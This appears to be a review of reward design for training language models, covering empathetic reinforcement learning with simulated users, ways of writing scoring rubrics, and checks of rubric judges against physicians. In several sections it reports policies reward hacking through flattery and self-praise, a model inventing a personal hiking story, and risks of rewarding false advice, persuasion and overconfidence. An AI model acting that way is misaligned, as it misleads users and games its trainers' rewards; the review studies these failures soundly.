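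In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) used other models to score the RLVER policy on the same benchmark. Its gain over the untrained model was 37 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 46 with Gemini-2.5-Pro and 33 with GPT-5.5, compared with 66 in the earlier scoring by DeepSeek-V3. The policy still improved when other models scored it, but a good part of the original gain seems specific to the simulator used in training.

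### A score for each turn

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MICA*, reward each reply for how much closer it brings the user to having their needs met. They describe the user's state with three numbers. Cognitive empathy concerns being understood, affective empathy concerns having one's feelings recognised and soothed, and proactive empathy concerns gaining the confidence to act. Negative numbers stand for unmet needs, and zero on all three means that the user needs nothing more. After each reply, a judge decides how far to move each number. The reward is the reduction in the distance from zero:

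rₜ = φₜ₋₁ − φₜ, where φ = √(x² + y² + z²)

Suppose a user starts at (−4, −3, 0), a distance of 5 from the origin. A reply that earns three points for affective empathy moves the user to (−4, 0, 0), so the distance falls to 4 and the reward is 1. Three points for cognitive empathy, which this user needs more, would move the user to (−1, −3, 0), and the reward would be 1.84.

Rewarding the change in distance is important because the distance itself depends mostly on earlier turns. If the distance were the reward, a poor reply to a user who already feels better would score higher than an excellent reply to someone in despair. In one test, Qwen3-8B scored 13.3 on the support benchmark EMPA before training, 18.2 after training on the distance, and 38.5 after training on the change.

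To include delayed effects, MICA also calculates a return for each reply by adding the rewards of all later turns to the reply's own, with each later turn counting 5% less than the one before. The reply's advantage is the average of two comparisons. The first compares its return with the returns at the same turn number in the other conversations, and the second compares its immediate reward with all the immediate rewards in the group. The comparison is only approximate because the replies still answer different messages, but it needs no extra conversations.

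For comparison, ordinary GRPO used the sum of the same per-turn rewards as a single score for each conversation. The intermediate distances cancel in that sum, leaving the starting distance minus the final one, so this is effectively a score given at the end. On EMPA, GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 15.7 to 28.2, while MICA raised it to 58.2. For Qwen3-32B, the scores were 68.9 before this training, 73.6 with GRPO and 84.2 with MICA. Both methods used 727 scenarios, with four conversations per scenario and Qwen3-235B as the simulated user and judge. For the smaller models, judging alone took about half an hour per training step.

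This is good evidence that turn-level credit helps a policy raise the score it trains on, but weaker evidence that it improves the support the policy gives. EMPA uses the same kind of simulated user and the same three needs as the training, with Gemini-2.5-Pro as both user and judge. On EmoBench, a set of 400 handwritten multiple-choice questions about emotions, Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 51.5% to 54.2%, although such questions do not test conversation. Zhang and colleagues also trained with three different judges, and the results differed by at most 2.7 points on EMPA. That rules out dependence on one judge's biases but not a bias that all three share, and they report no human ratings.

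Turn-level credit also requires a judge that can distinguish between turns. In a sample conversation from the paper, a user celebrates having learned to parallel park, and the judge gives 11 of the policy's 12 replies the same score, one point for each need. The only reply with a different score calls the user's driving licence a medal earned along the way.

As a side effect, the emphasis on later turns lengthened conversations. The average grew from 27 to 32 turns as Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of the return from zero to its maximum. They consider this desirable because support often takes time. But successful conversations also grew longer, so the simulated users took longer to feel better.

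### Priorities that change during the conversation

MICA's judge uses the same three needs and definitions at every turn. In CARE, the method of Huang and colleagues, a separate model writes a new rubric each turn. It reads the conversation so far, divides a total weight of 1 among cognitive, affective and proactive empathy, and lists criteria under each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scores the policy's candidate replies on every criterion. The program averages the scores within each kind of empathy and takes the weighted sum of these averages.

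Suppose a consoling reply scores 0.4 for cognitive, 0.9 for affective and 0.3 for proactive empathy, and a clarifying reply scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4. Early in a painful conversation, with weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the consoling reply has the higher weighted total, 0.68 to 0.56. Later, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the clarifying reply has the higher total, 0.67 to 0.47.

Human preferences enter the reward through the model that writes the rubrics. It learned from about 1,500 example rubrics and 2,800 pairs of replies in which human annotators had chosen the better one. It earned its own reward when its rubric led the judge to score the chosen reply higher. On 166 new pairs, its rubrics led the judge to score the annotators' choice higher 59% of the time and the other reply higher 29% of the time. The rest were ties.

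Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 100 steps on eight-turn conversations, with CARE in place of RLVER's reward. The policy scored 91.4 on the simulated-mood benchmark, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, compared with 46.5 for RLVER and 79.0 for MICA. Part of the lead over RLVER comes from using a score per turn instead of one final score. In other runs that held part of the rubric fixed, the score fell to 64.2 with the weights set at a third each and to 41.6 with fixed criteria, so adapting the criteria mattered more than adapting the weights.

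The measured gain depends heavily on the judge. On EMPA, CARE's lead over the untrained model was 80 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, 68 with Gemini-2.5-Pro and 15 with GPT-5.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is from the same model family as the judge that supplied the training reward, although GPT-5.5 may simply be stricter.

Human raters also preferred CARE. Fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds picked the best of three replies without knowing which system wrote which. They chose CARE 51.5% of the time, RLVER 24.6% and MICA 23.9%. RLVER and MICA were nearly tied, although the three judges had scored MICA 18 to 32 points higher than RLVER on the simulated-mood benchmark. The annotators saw single replies, so they may have missed strengths that show only over a whole conversation. Even so, human readers may not notice a lead of that size on a simulator's scale.

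### Trying out the next two turns

*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) measures the delayed effects of a reply by continuing the conversation. The program saves the simulated user's state at a given point, and the policy writes four candidate replies. For each candidate, the program restores the saved state and runs the conversation forward. The reward is the change in two scores, one for emotional relief and one for cognitive progress, meaning how well the user understands the problem and what to do about it. GRPO can compare the candidates fairly because they all answer the same message from the same user. The number of conversations stays manageable because each branch is short. Looking two turns ahead worked best, since one turn missed delayed effects and a third added noise from later replies.

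The weights of the two scores depend on how agitated the user is. The simulator uses an upside-down U-shaped curve, on which people are most open to guidance when moderately agitated and need comfort when very agitated or very listless. In one example, agitation falls from 0.55 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the weight of emotional relief falls from 0.71 to 0.61. Bo and colleagues base the curve's shape on psychological theory and draw each user's version at random, so the weights do not come from observing real people.

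When one score rises and the other falls, the method switches to equal weights. With weights of 0.8 for relief and 0.2 for progress, a gain of 4 in relief and a loss of 5 in progress would give a reward of +2.2, but with equal weights the reward is −0.5. A larger gain could still outweigh the loss. *FACES* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for single replies when the policy's input includes the user's face. It multiplies the average score for understanding the user by the scores for support strategy and for the final reply. A reply with a strategy score of 0.1 therefore cannot receive a reward above 0.1, however well the policy identifies the user's emotions.

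With DeepSeek-v3.2 running the simulator, the average of the two user scores rose from 58.9 for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B to 79.1, compared with 66.9 for RLVER. As with Kardia-R1, much of the gain came before reinforcement learning, when the policy imitated replies that DeepSeek-v3.2 had rewritten with access to the user's hidden needs. This raised the score to 73.5. On simulated users with different agitation curves, reinforcement learning added only 1.7 points beyond imitation.

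Four college students compared complete conversations and preferred the new method to RLVER on most points, including overall support. College students also checked 100 steps of the simulator, but the bar was low, since a rating of 3 out of 5 counted as reasonable. When GPT-4o-mini ran the simulator, RLVER's lead over the untrained model shrank from 8 points to 2, which again shows how much the results depend on the model running the simulator. The new method's result in that test is doubtful because its three figures match, to the second decimal, those given elsewhere in the paper for GPT-4o on the original simulator. One set is probably a copying error.

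### No term for factual accuracy

None of these five rewards contains a term for factual accuracy. Kardia-R1 comes closest to a fixed check, but its known answer is the user's emotion. Its safety criterion would catch dangerous advice but not a harmless falsehood. RLVER rewards only mood, and MICA rewards only progress on the three needs. CARE could produce a criterion about accuracy for a particular turn, but none of its three headings requires one. In the November 2026 method, the simulator's prompts cover whether a reply offers a solution when the user wants one and whether the user's thinking has progressed, but not whether the solution is right.

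A false statement can still lower these rewards by accident. If the model playing the user has learned that antibiotics do nothing for a cold, its character may doubt advice to take them. But the model is supposed to stay in character, and a worried character who knows little about medicine might well be relieved. The policy would then receive a reward for false advice. This adds to the known risk that training for warmth lowers accuracy.

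Huang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B solved 73.6% of a set of maths problems both before and after training with CARE. The training evidently preserved the model's ability in maths, but tests of general ability like this one do not measure whether a model tells an upset person the truth.

### What a simulated user's mood can show

A simulated user's mood can show whether a reply suits the scripted character. If the character wants to vent, early advice lowers the mood, so the policy can learn to listen first. The mood gives information about the character's hidden intention that is unavailable to a judge given only the conversation. The human comparisons suggest that the simulators correctly identify which of these systems gives the best replies, but not how far apart the others are.

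A simulated user's mood at the end of a conversation does not reliably show whether the replies would have helped a real person, because the simulation leaves out what happens afterward. A character advised to phone an estranged brother never makes the call or finds out if the advice was wrong. Some of the most useful replies also make people feel worse at first. A man who has put his chest pain down to stress needs to hear that he should call an ambulance, and he may end the conversation more frightened. Simulating two more turns would not solve this, because the advice helps him only once he gets to the hospital.

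The human raters in these studies are similarly limited because they read other people's conversations. They can judge whether a reply is kind and attentive, but not what happened to the user afterward. To find out, researchers would have to ask real users days or weeks later whether the problem had eased, and the evaluations of these five systems include no such follow-up. A good mood could even hide harm, since a user who has come to depend on the chatbot may still end every conversation happy. Huang and colleagues warn that a reward like theirs can make a policy more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend watching for manipulation and over-reliance.

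## How scoring rubrics are written

Developers can use the same rubric for all prompts or give each prompt its own. A training set may contain tens of thousands of prompts, so a language model usually writes the separate rubrics. The material it works from, such as a good answer or a pair of replies to compare, strongly affects the result.

### Fixed principles and single-prompt rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues tested a fixed rubric with four equally weighted criteria:

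- The information is correct.
- The reply covers all essential parts of the question.
- It is concise.
- It meets the user's practical needs.

A single-prompt rubric names what a good answer to one particular question contains. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* includes an example in which the user mentions the suffering that wars cause, then asks whether a thumb war is violent, physically or psychologically. Four of the six criteria, in shortened form, are:

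- Say whether a thumb war is violent (hard rule).
- Consider both physical and psychological violence (hard rule).
- Define the relevant concepts accurately (principle).
- Support the conclusion with reasoning or evidence (principle).

One of the two candidate replies discussed armed conflict and never mentioned thumb wars. JudgeLRM-7B, which had no rubric, preferred that reply and called it detailed and accurate. A judge with the rubric rejected it for not answering the question. The fixed list also requires a complete answer, but the judge has to work out what a complete answer would contain.

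In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a criterion constitutive if it includes the knowledge needed to apply it, such as "explains that water expands on freezing because of hydrogen bonding". A presupposing criterion, such as "gives an accurate explanation", requires the judge to supply that knowledge. They measured how well four judges agreed with Claude Sonnet 4 using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The average was 0.72 for constitutive criteria and 0.61 for presupposing ones, although the sample had only 59 presupposing criteria.

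Training with rubrics written for a single prompt also produced better policies. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of criteria did worse than a separate rubric for each question because the list left out what each question required. Zhang and colleagues trained a shopping assistant and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate its helpfulness, which was 55.1 with verifiable rewards alone, 58.7 with fixed principles and 67.6 with a rubric for each query. Combining the fixed principles with the query rubrics barely changed the rating, at 67.8, but the principles largely stopped the assistant from recommending an item twice or inventing item IDs.

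Rubrics written by people show the same pattern. In *RubricRAG* (2026), query-specific rubrics were better at telling a human-written reply from one generated to fit randomly chosen rubrics. This test was fairly easy because the weaker reply had been generated to meet the wrong criteria.

Fixed principles do have the practical advantage that people can read and argue about all of them, which nobody can do with 100,000 separate rubrics.

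### Kimi K2's fixed principles

Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a chat model that judges its own replies on tasks where answers can't be checked automatically. Its developers first trained it as a judge on human and other preference data. During reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies to a prompt, then compares them in pairs and ranks them. It applies three core rubrics, two prescriptive rubrics, and criteria that human annotators wrote for particular kinds of instruction.

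The core rubrics describe the conduct that the developers want:

- **Clarity and relevance:** the reply is brief, sticks to the question and, if the user wants a choice, gives a single clear answer.
- **Conversational fluency and engagement:** the reply keeps the dialogue flowing, adapts its tone and uses follow-up questions sparingly.
- **Objective and grounded interaction:** the reply neither flatters the user nor comments on how odd or interesting the request is.

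The two prescriptive rubrics are meant to stop reward hacking. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and the other forbids any sentence that explains why the reply is good or how well it meets the request. Even a mandatory rubric does not automatically disqualify a reply that breaks it, since the judge model may weigh the rubric against its own assessment of quality.

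A model that judges its own replies could come to reward whatever it already tends to write. Kimi Team therefore keeps updating the model's judging with replies to prompts that have verifiable rewards, such as maths problems. Kimi Team expects the improvement to carry over to subjective tasks but reports no experiment that isolates this effect. The finished model ranked fifth on a public leaderboard based on more than 3,000 user votes, but that result reflects its whole training. Maths problems may well teach a judge to notice errors, but it is less clear how they could teach it to recognise when a follow-up question would be welcome.

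Kimi Team acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident replies even when a question is ambiguous or subjective, because the clarity rubric rewards a single decisive answer and the prescriptive rules penalise disclaimers such as "I might be wrong". The model may therefore sometimes overstate its certainty. For example, it could give a firm yes to a user who asks whether to move in with a new partner, when the answer depends on their circumstances. Neither of the two published prescriptive rules mentions disclaimers, so either the list is incomplete or the judge applies the rules more broadly than they are worded.

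### Rubrics written from reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues set four requirements for a rubric. It should draw on expert knowledge of the facts and reasoning that a correct answer needs. It should cover several aspects of quality as well as common mistakes. It should give more weight to important criteria, so that correctness counts for more than style. Each criterion should also be self-contained, so that a judge can apply it without looking anything up.

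"Rubrics as Rewards" had no experts to write its 40,000 rubrics, so it used reference answers as a substitute. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones. Each model received a question and its reference answer, and was told to write 7 to 20 criteria and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, close to the minimum.

One medical question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates that full correction would take 780 units but recommends starting with about 150. The rubric gives five points each for using the right formula and for recommending about 150 units, and four for explaining why the first dose is only partial. Such a rubric is easy to apply, but if the reference answer were wrong, responses that repeated its mistake would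 earn points.

Some reference answers provide little guidance. One chemistry question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers") affect solubility. The reference answer states only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol, so the model had to supply most of the rubric itself. It assigned four points to explaining how immulcifiers work. A reply that pointed out that the word does not exist could lose those points.

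Pitfalls are easy to word backwards. In the bicarbonate rubric, the pitfall, weighted −1, is that the reply "does not mention" the risks of overcorrection. The chemistry pitfall has the same weight but says that the answer must not make a certain false assumption. A judge that takes that wording literally would deduct a point from a reply that avoids the assumption.

Gunjal and colleagues turned the rubrics into rewards in two ways. One was a weighted average of yes/no verdicts, in which essential criteria counted 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. The other was a holistic score from 1 to 10, which did better overall.

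The best rubric method beat direct scoring without a rubric by a relative margin of up to 31% on HealthBench (seven or eight points out of 100) and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The GPQA-Diamond gain does not depend on a judge's opinion, because the questions have known answers.

In that comparison, giving the judge only a reference answer worked almost as well as a rubric. The rubrics had a clearer advantage when the researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

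| What the judge received besides the prompt and reply | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written by doctors | 34.8 |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |

A reference answer helped about as much as a rubric written without one, and a rubric based on a reference answer helped most. The doctors' rubrics did no better than those a model derived from good answers. At least in medicine, experts may therefore do as much good by writing answers as by writing rubrics.

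Tests of the other requirements had mixed results. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score from 37.2 to 34.9, which supports the requirement for broad coverage. But removing the importance labels raised it to 38.8, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. The model may have assigned the labels poorly, or the judge may have weighted the criteria well without them.

### Rubicon and its defence rubric

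Huang and colleagues collected more than 10,000 rubrics for a model called Rubicon. People wrote some, language models wrote others, and the two produced the rest together over several rounds. A rubric might apply to a single prompt, a type of task or a whole dataset. Relying on one rubric risked reward hacking, but adding many more indiscriminately brought only small gains, so the researchers tested each set before using it.

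The training had two stages because different skills interfered with one another. Training only on creative and empathetic tasks lowered the score on IFEval, which checks whether replies follow exact instructions, by 5.9 points. Training only on instruction-following lowered the score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, by 2.2 points. The first stage therefore taught the model to follow instructions, using fixed checks and general rubrics. The second added creative and social tasks, with reference answers and rubrics for individual prompts.

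Training on about 5,000 examples raised the base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from an average of 65.3 to 70.5 over seven benchmarks. More than a third of this gain came from Judgemark, which tests how well a model grades creative writing rather than how well it writes. The EQ-Bench3 score rose by 6.2 points, while the IFEval score fell by 1.9. Outside these seven benchmarks, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond fell from 63.0% to 60.4%, and a coding score fell from 63.8 to 59.4.

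Huang and colleagues also wanted the rubrics to make their model, Rubicon, sound less like an AI. One rubric describes a plain narrative style, with simple sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion. In their example, a user asks, "When in your life have you felt the most alive?" The base model replied that it had no personal experiences and offered to help the user reflect on theirs. Rubicon described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps on which its body was "a symphony of ache". The rubric rewards an authentic voice but has no criterion for whether the story is true. The user might have wanted fiction but did not ask for it.

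Early training runs, especially those that focused on a few skills, soon ended in reward hacking. The researchers examined replies with unusually high rewards and found recurring patterns. They wrote a defence rubric for the later stages that covers two of these patterns: praise for the user's question and praise for the reply itself. Kimi Team's prescriptive rules forbid nearly the same things.

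Under the defence rubric, a language model first checks only the first sentence of a reply for praise of the question, so "This is a great question" counts but "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field" does not. It then searches the whole text for favourable comments on the reply itself, such as a closing note that calls it comprehensive. Any reply with either feature gets a reward of zero, however good the rest is.

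Huang and colleagues report that the defence rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and allowed longer training, but give no figures for its effect. As worded, the rubric would still allow a compliment that came in the second sentence or praised the user instead of the question, such as "You're clearly a very thoughtful person". Kimi Team's rule covers compliments to the user but also applies only to the opening.

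### Comparing a stronger reply with a weaker one

People often find it easier to say why one reply is better than another than to list everything a good reply needs. Several automatic methods likewise give a language model replies to compare when it writes a rubric. OpenRubrics, the dataset used to train the model that wrote the thumb-war rubric, derives its criteria from pairs of replies with a known preference. It divides the criteria into hard rules and looser principles, then filters out rubrics that do not match that preference.

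*QUBRIC* compares a stronger reply from a more capable model with a weaker one from the policy before reinforcement learning. The rubric writer extracts the prompt's explicit requirements, then looks for content that only the stronger reply includes. It also notes what the two replies have in common and splits broad criteria into smaller ones. The resulting rubric focuses on what the policy has yet to learn. Training with these rubrics raised the policy's score from 71.0 to 76.5 on the difficult prompts in ArenaHard, a chat benchmark in which a language model compares replies. Rubrics based on the stronger reply alone raised it only to 71.1.

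A stronger reply may also be longer or more neatly formatted, and a careless rubric writer could turn those features into criteria. *QUBRIC* therefore instructs the writer to reward substance, not format. This instruction may not always work, since some differences in format look like differences in substance. For instance, a reply with six headings may appear more complete than one with the same content in two paragraphs.

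A rubric's quality also depends on the question. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model on users' original questions, its ArenaHard score fell from its starting point to 68.6. Many of these questions were so open-ended that the criteria became vague. Making the questions more specific could also cause problems. One user asked what testosterone level is safe for men. A model told only to narrow the question rewrote it to be about the limit in a named 2018 guideline. All four sampled replies then failed all six criteria, so the rubric gave the policy nothing to learn from.

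Zhang and colleagues addressed this by extracting key points from several good answers and building a scenario around one or two of them. The testosterone question became a case about an Olympic powerlifter with an unusually high reading, and 10 of its 13 criteria distinguished between replies. The researchers then kept only questions on which the policy met 20–50% of the criteria. Without that filter, the ArenaHard score was 69.7, slightly below the starting point. The drawback for conversation is that the policy is trained on tidy case studies, while many users will still ask short, vague questions like the original.

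### Refining rubrics from coarse to fine

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents about 110,000 rubrics built in three stages. First, a model drafts criteria from the prompt and a reference reply, following rules for good rubrics such as testing one thing per criterion. Second, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, produce drafts, and a model merges them to remove duplicates and conflicts. Third, a model compares two of the best replies and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about whether the code handles a rare case efficiently.

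Each stage improved the trained policy. Qwen3-14B scored 60.9 on HealthBench when trained with rubrics from a single model and a simple prompt. Its score rose to 63.8 with the first stage, 65.0 with the second and 66.2 with the third. Li and colleagues also rewrote the rubrics for Gunjal and colleagues' medical questions, which raised the score from 47.7 to 62.1. Because the questions stayed the same, this is good evidence that the rubrics caused the gain. But RubricHub's medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria, and HealthBench also awards points criterion by criterion, so some of the gain may come from responses that cover more points rather than give better advice.

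With an extra round of imitation before reinforcement learning, the policy scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above GPT-5's 67.2. But it scored only 58.5 on GPQA-Diamond, where GPT-5 scored 85.7, so it is not the better model for medical or scientific questions in general. On the second version of ArenaHard, which tests chat, it scored 74.4, compared with 21.0 for the developer's own chat version of Qwen3-14B. A language model also judges that benchmark, and the rubrics were not the only cause of the improvement, because the imitation examples came from GPT-5.1. Only about 9% of RubricHub's prompts come from ordinary chat.

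In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue on theoretical grounds for concentrating on the best replies, because over-optimisation comes mainly from failing to distinguish excellent replies from very good ones. As training progresses, the policy writes fewer poor replies, so a judge's ability to recognise them matters less. If every good reply satisfies the rubric, it no longer shows the policy how to improve, and other features that affect the judge can decide the ranking.

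The policy rarely writes excellent replies early in training, so the rubric writer needs examples from elsewhere, such as a stronger model. A reward model trained on such examples might learn to recognise the stronger model's style. Zhang and colleagues argue that a rubric is less vulnerable to this problem because its criteria can describe what made the examples good without copying their incidental features. In their experiments, rubrics based on comparisons between diverse, very good replies substantially reduced over-optimisation.

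### Training the rubric writer with the judge

A sensible-looking rubric can still lead a particular judge to the wrong verdict. Rubric-ARM, the method behind the thumb-war example, trains the rubric writer and the judge together on pairs of replies with a known preference. Both start as copies of Qwen3-8B trained to imitate example rubrics and judgments. In one phase, the writer stays fixed while the judge learns to pick the preferred reply using the writer's rubrics. In the next, the judge stays fixed while the writer receives a reward of 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the preferred reply and 0 if not.

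Qwen3-8B averaged 58.9 across a set of judging benchmarks when prompted to write rubrics and judge with them. Rubric-RM, a version trained only by imitation, scored 70.1, and alternating between training the writer and the judge raised the score to 74.8. The score was lower, at 72.4, when the writer was trained before the judge in each round, probably because a weak judge often reaches the wrong verdict even with a good rubric, which makes the writer's rewards noisier.

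The combined system also worked as a reward. For each prompt, *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* compares every sampled reply with a baseline reply from the same policy, once in each order. The sampled reply receives a reward of ½ for each comparison it wins. With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter policy's average score across instruction-following and chat benchmarks rose from 46.8 to 55.4. It reached 52.3 when another trained judge, RM-R1, supplied the reward.

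This method rewards a rubric for leading to the right verdict, even if its reasons are poor. If labellers usually preferred longer replies, a criterion that asks for extensive detail would often earn the writer a reward. The labellers' bias would then be written in the rubric, where it is at least easier to find than in a reward model.

### When a model writes rubrics for itself

The simplest arrangement is for one model to write a rubric and then judge with it, without special training. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) tested this on 300 pairs in which the worse reply has the more appealing style. Their judges, based on Tulu3-8B and Qwen3-8B, had learned to judge without rubrics. On average, the self-written rubrics did not help. Accuracy fell from 50.3% to 48.3% for Tulu3 and rose from 61.0% to 62.4% for Qwen3.

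This average combines large gains and large losses. GPT-5 rated the rubrics by how well they captured the purpose of the prompt and separated the better reply from the worse. Accuracy rose to 58.5% for Tulu3 and 74.7% for Qwen3 with highly rated rubrics, and fell to 39.6% and 49.3% with poorly rated ones. GPT-5 took the correct preference into account when it rated the rubrics, so these figures probably overstate how well anyone could pick out the good ones in advance. But they do show that a bad rubric can cause a judge to choose the worse reply when it would have chosen correctly without the rubric.

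On four judging benchmarks, rubrics from the larger Qwen3-32B raised Tulu3's average accuracy from 55.0% to 70.4%, while rubrics Tulu3 wrote itself lowered it to 52.8%. Rubrics from a capable model can still reduce accuracy on some tasks. In the Rubric-ARM experiments, rubrics from GPT-4.1-mini raised Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's average from 64.9 to 71.3 but lowered its accuracy on one set of ordinary chat replies from 89.6% to 79.6%. For simple conversation, a list of requirements may draw the judge away from an overall assessment that was already reliable.

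Gunjal and colleagues' results look more favourable to small rubric writers. Rubrics that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote without reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 31.9, compared with 23.9 for direct scoring. This was within about a point of the result with a 72-billion-parameter writer. But a different model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the responses, and HealthBench rewards thorough coverage. A rubric can encourage a policy to cover more points even if it doesn't reduce the judge's bias towards an appealing style.

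*C2* also trains the judge to reject bad rubrics. For each pair of replies, a model writes 16 rubrics, and *C2* measures how far each one moves the judge towards or away from the correct verdict. The most helpful and the most misleading rubrics become training examples. The rubric-writing model learns to produce rubrics like the helpful one, and the judge learns to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before giving a verdict. If the judge labels the rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without the rubric.

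This raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu3 and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3. Qwen3's new accuracy matched its result with rubrics from the 32-billion-parameter model. Learning to reject bad rubrics contributed more than learning to write good ones. When Kawabata and Sugawara supplied poor rubrics for 90% of the pairs, the Qwen3 judge trained with *C2* was right about 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the ordinary judge. Tulu3 was worse at telling good rubrics from bad ones and sometimes rejected useful rubrics, so when 90% of the rubrics were good, it did slightly worse than the judge that always followed them.

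## Checking a judge and its rubric before training

Before using a judge in training, a developer can have it grade replies that experts have already graded, one criterion at a time, and compare the verdicts. The share of verdicts that match, which is the obvious figure to report, can be high even when half the credit the judge gives is undeserved.

### Why 90% agreement can mislead

Suppose a criterion requires the reply to name the warning signs that call for a doctor, and the experts find that 100 of 1,000 replies meet it. The judge credits 95 of those 100, and also 90 of the other 900. It agrees with the experts on 905 replies, or 90.5%, compared with 90% for a judge that never gives credit. But of the 185 replies it credits, 90 (nearly half) don't name the warning signs.

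Two common measures correct for such imbalance. Balanced accuracy takes the share of correct verdicts among replies that meet the criterion, and the share among replies that don't, and averages the two. Macro F1 starts from a score for the verdict "met":

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of credits correctly given, FP the number wrongly given, and FN the number wrongly withheld. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, uses macro F1 because plain accuracy can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other.

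| Measure | Judge in the example | Judge that always says "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 90.5% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 50% |
| Macro F1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.62 | 0 |
| Credits that are wrong | 48.6% | (gives none) |

Balanced accuracy, macro F1 and kappa all give a low score to a judge that always says "no". They reveal the 90 undeserved credits in the example less clearly, and that judge's balanced accuracy is even higher than its plain accuracy. If half the replies met the criterion, a judge with the same error rates would give only 9.5% of its credits wrongly. False credits therefore make up the largest share of credits on criteria that the policy seldom meets, which are the ones it most needs to learn. A useful validation reports both error rates and the share of replies that meet each criterion.

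### How HealthBench's judge compares with physicians

The best-known check of a rubric judge comes from HealthBench, the OpenAI benchmark behind many of the scores above. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, it contains 5,000 multi-turn medical conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries. Each conversation ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the next reply. The physicians wrote criteria specific to each conversation and gave each criterion positive or negative points. A reply's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest possible total, so a harmful reply can score below zero.

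HealthBench tests its judge on a separate set of replies that physicians graded. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on 29,511 reply-criterion pairs, usually with two physicians per pair. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. Two people who answered "met" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of the pairs, so the physicians' agreement is only moderately better than chance.

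GPT-4.1, the original judge, reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. On the same set, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for the open model Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for physicians compared with one another. By this measure, both judges agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another.

However, the physicians' verdicts cover only 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, less than a thousandth of the total, so they provide little evidence of how well the judge handles a criterion written for one patient. Two judges that agree with physicians at similar rates can also give different scores. Gemma-4-31B scored another model's replies 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did in OpenAI's published result, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest conversations. The gap differed between types of criterion, so subtracting a constant would not remove it.

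The result also depends on how clear-cut the test items are. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, GPT-4.1 gave the right verdict on 189 of 197 items (95.9%). Two physicians had agreed almost perfectly on those items, with a kappa of 0.90.

Borgohain and Mariathas studied why physicians disagree in HealthBench. Differences in physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed most about whether a reply should seek more context (30% of combinations) and about emergency referrals (26%). The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Fuller test conversations might therefore help a little,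 although missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Real users often leave out information too, so a chat judge will have to grade many replies that experts would disagree about.

### Newer tests and current scores

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese health care and compared nine judge configurations with physicians on 997 verdicts. The judges' F1 scores ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.850. Two physicians compared with each other scored lower, at 0.756.

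That doesn't make the judges better than physicians. Hisada and colleagues compared the physicians with each other, but compared the judges with final answers reached after a review had settled the physicians' disagreements. If two physicians are each right 86% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree only about 76% of the time. The physicians' score of 0.756 is therefore roughly what we would expect if they were as accurate as the best judges.

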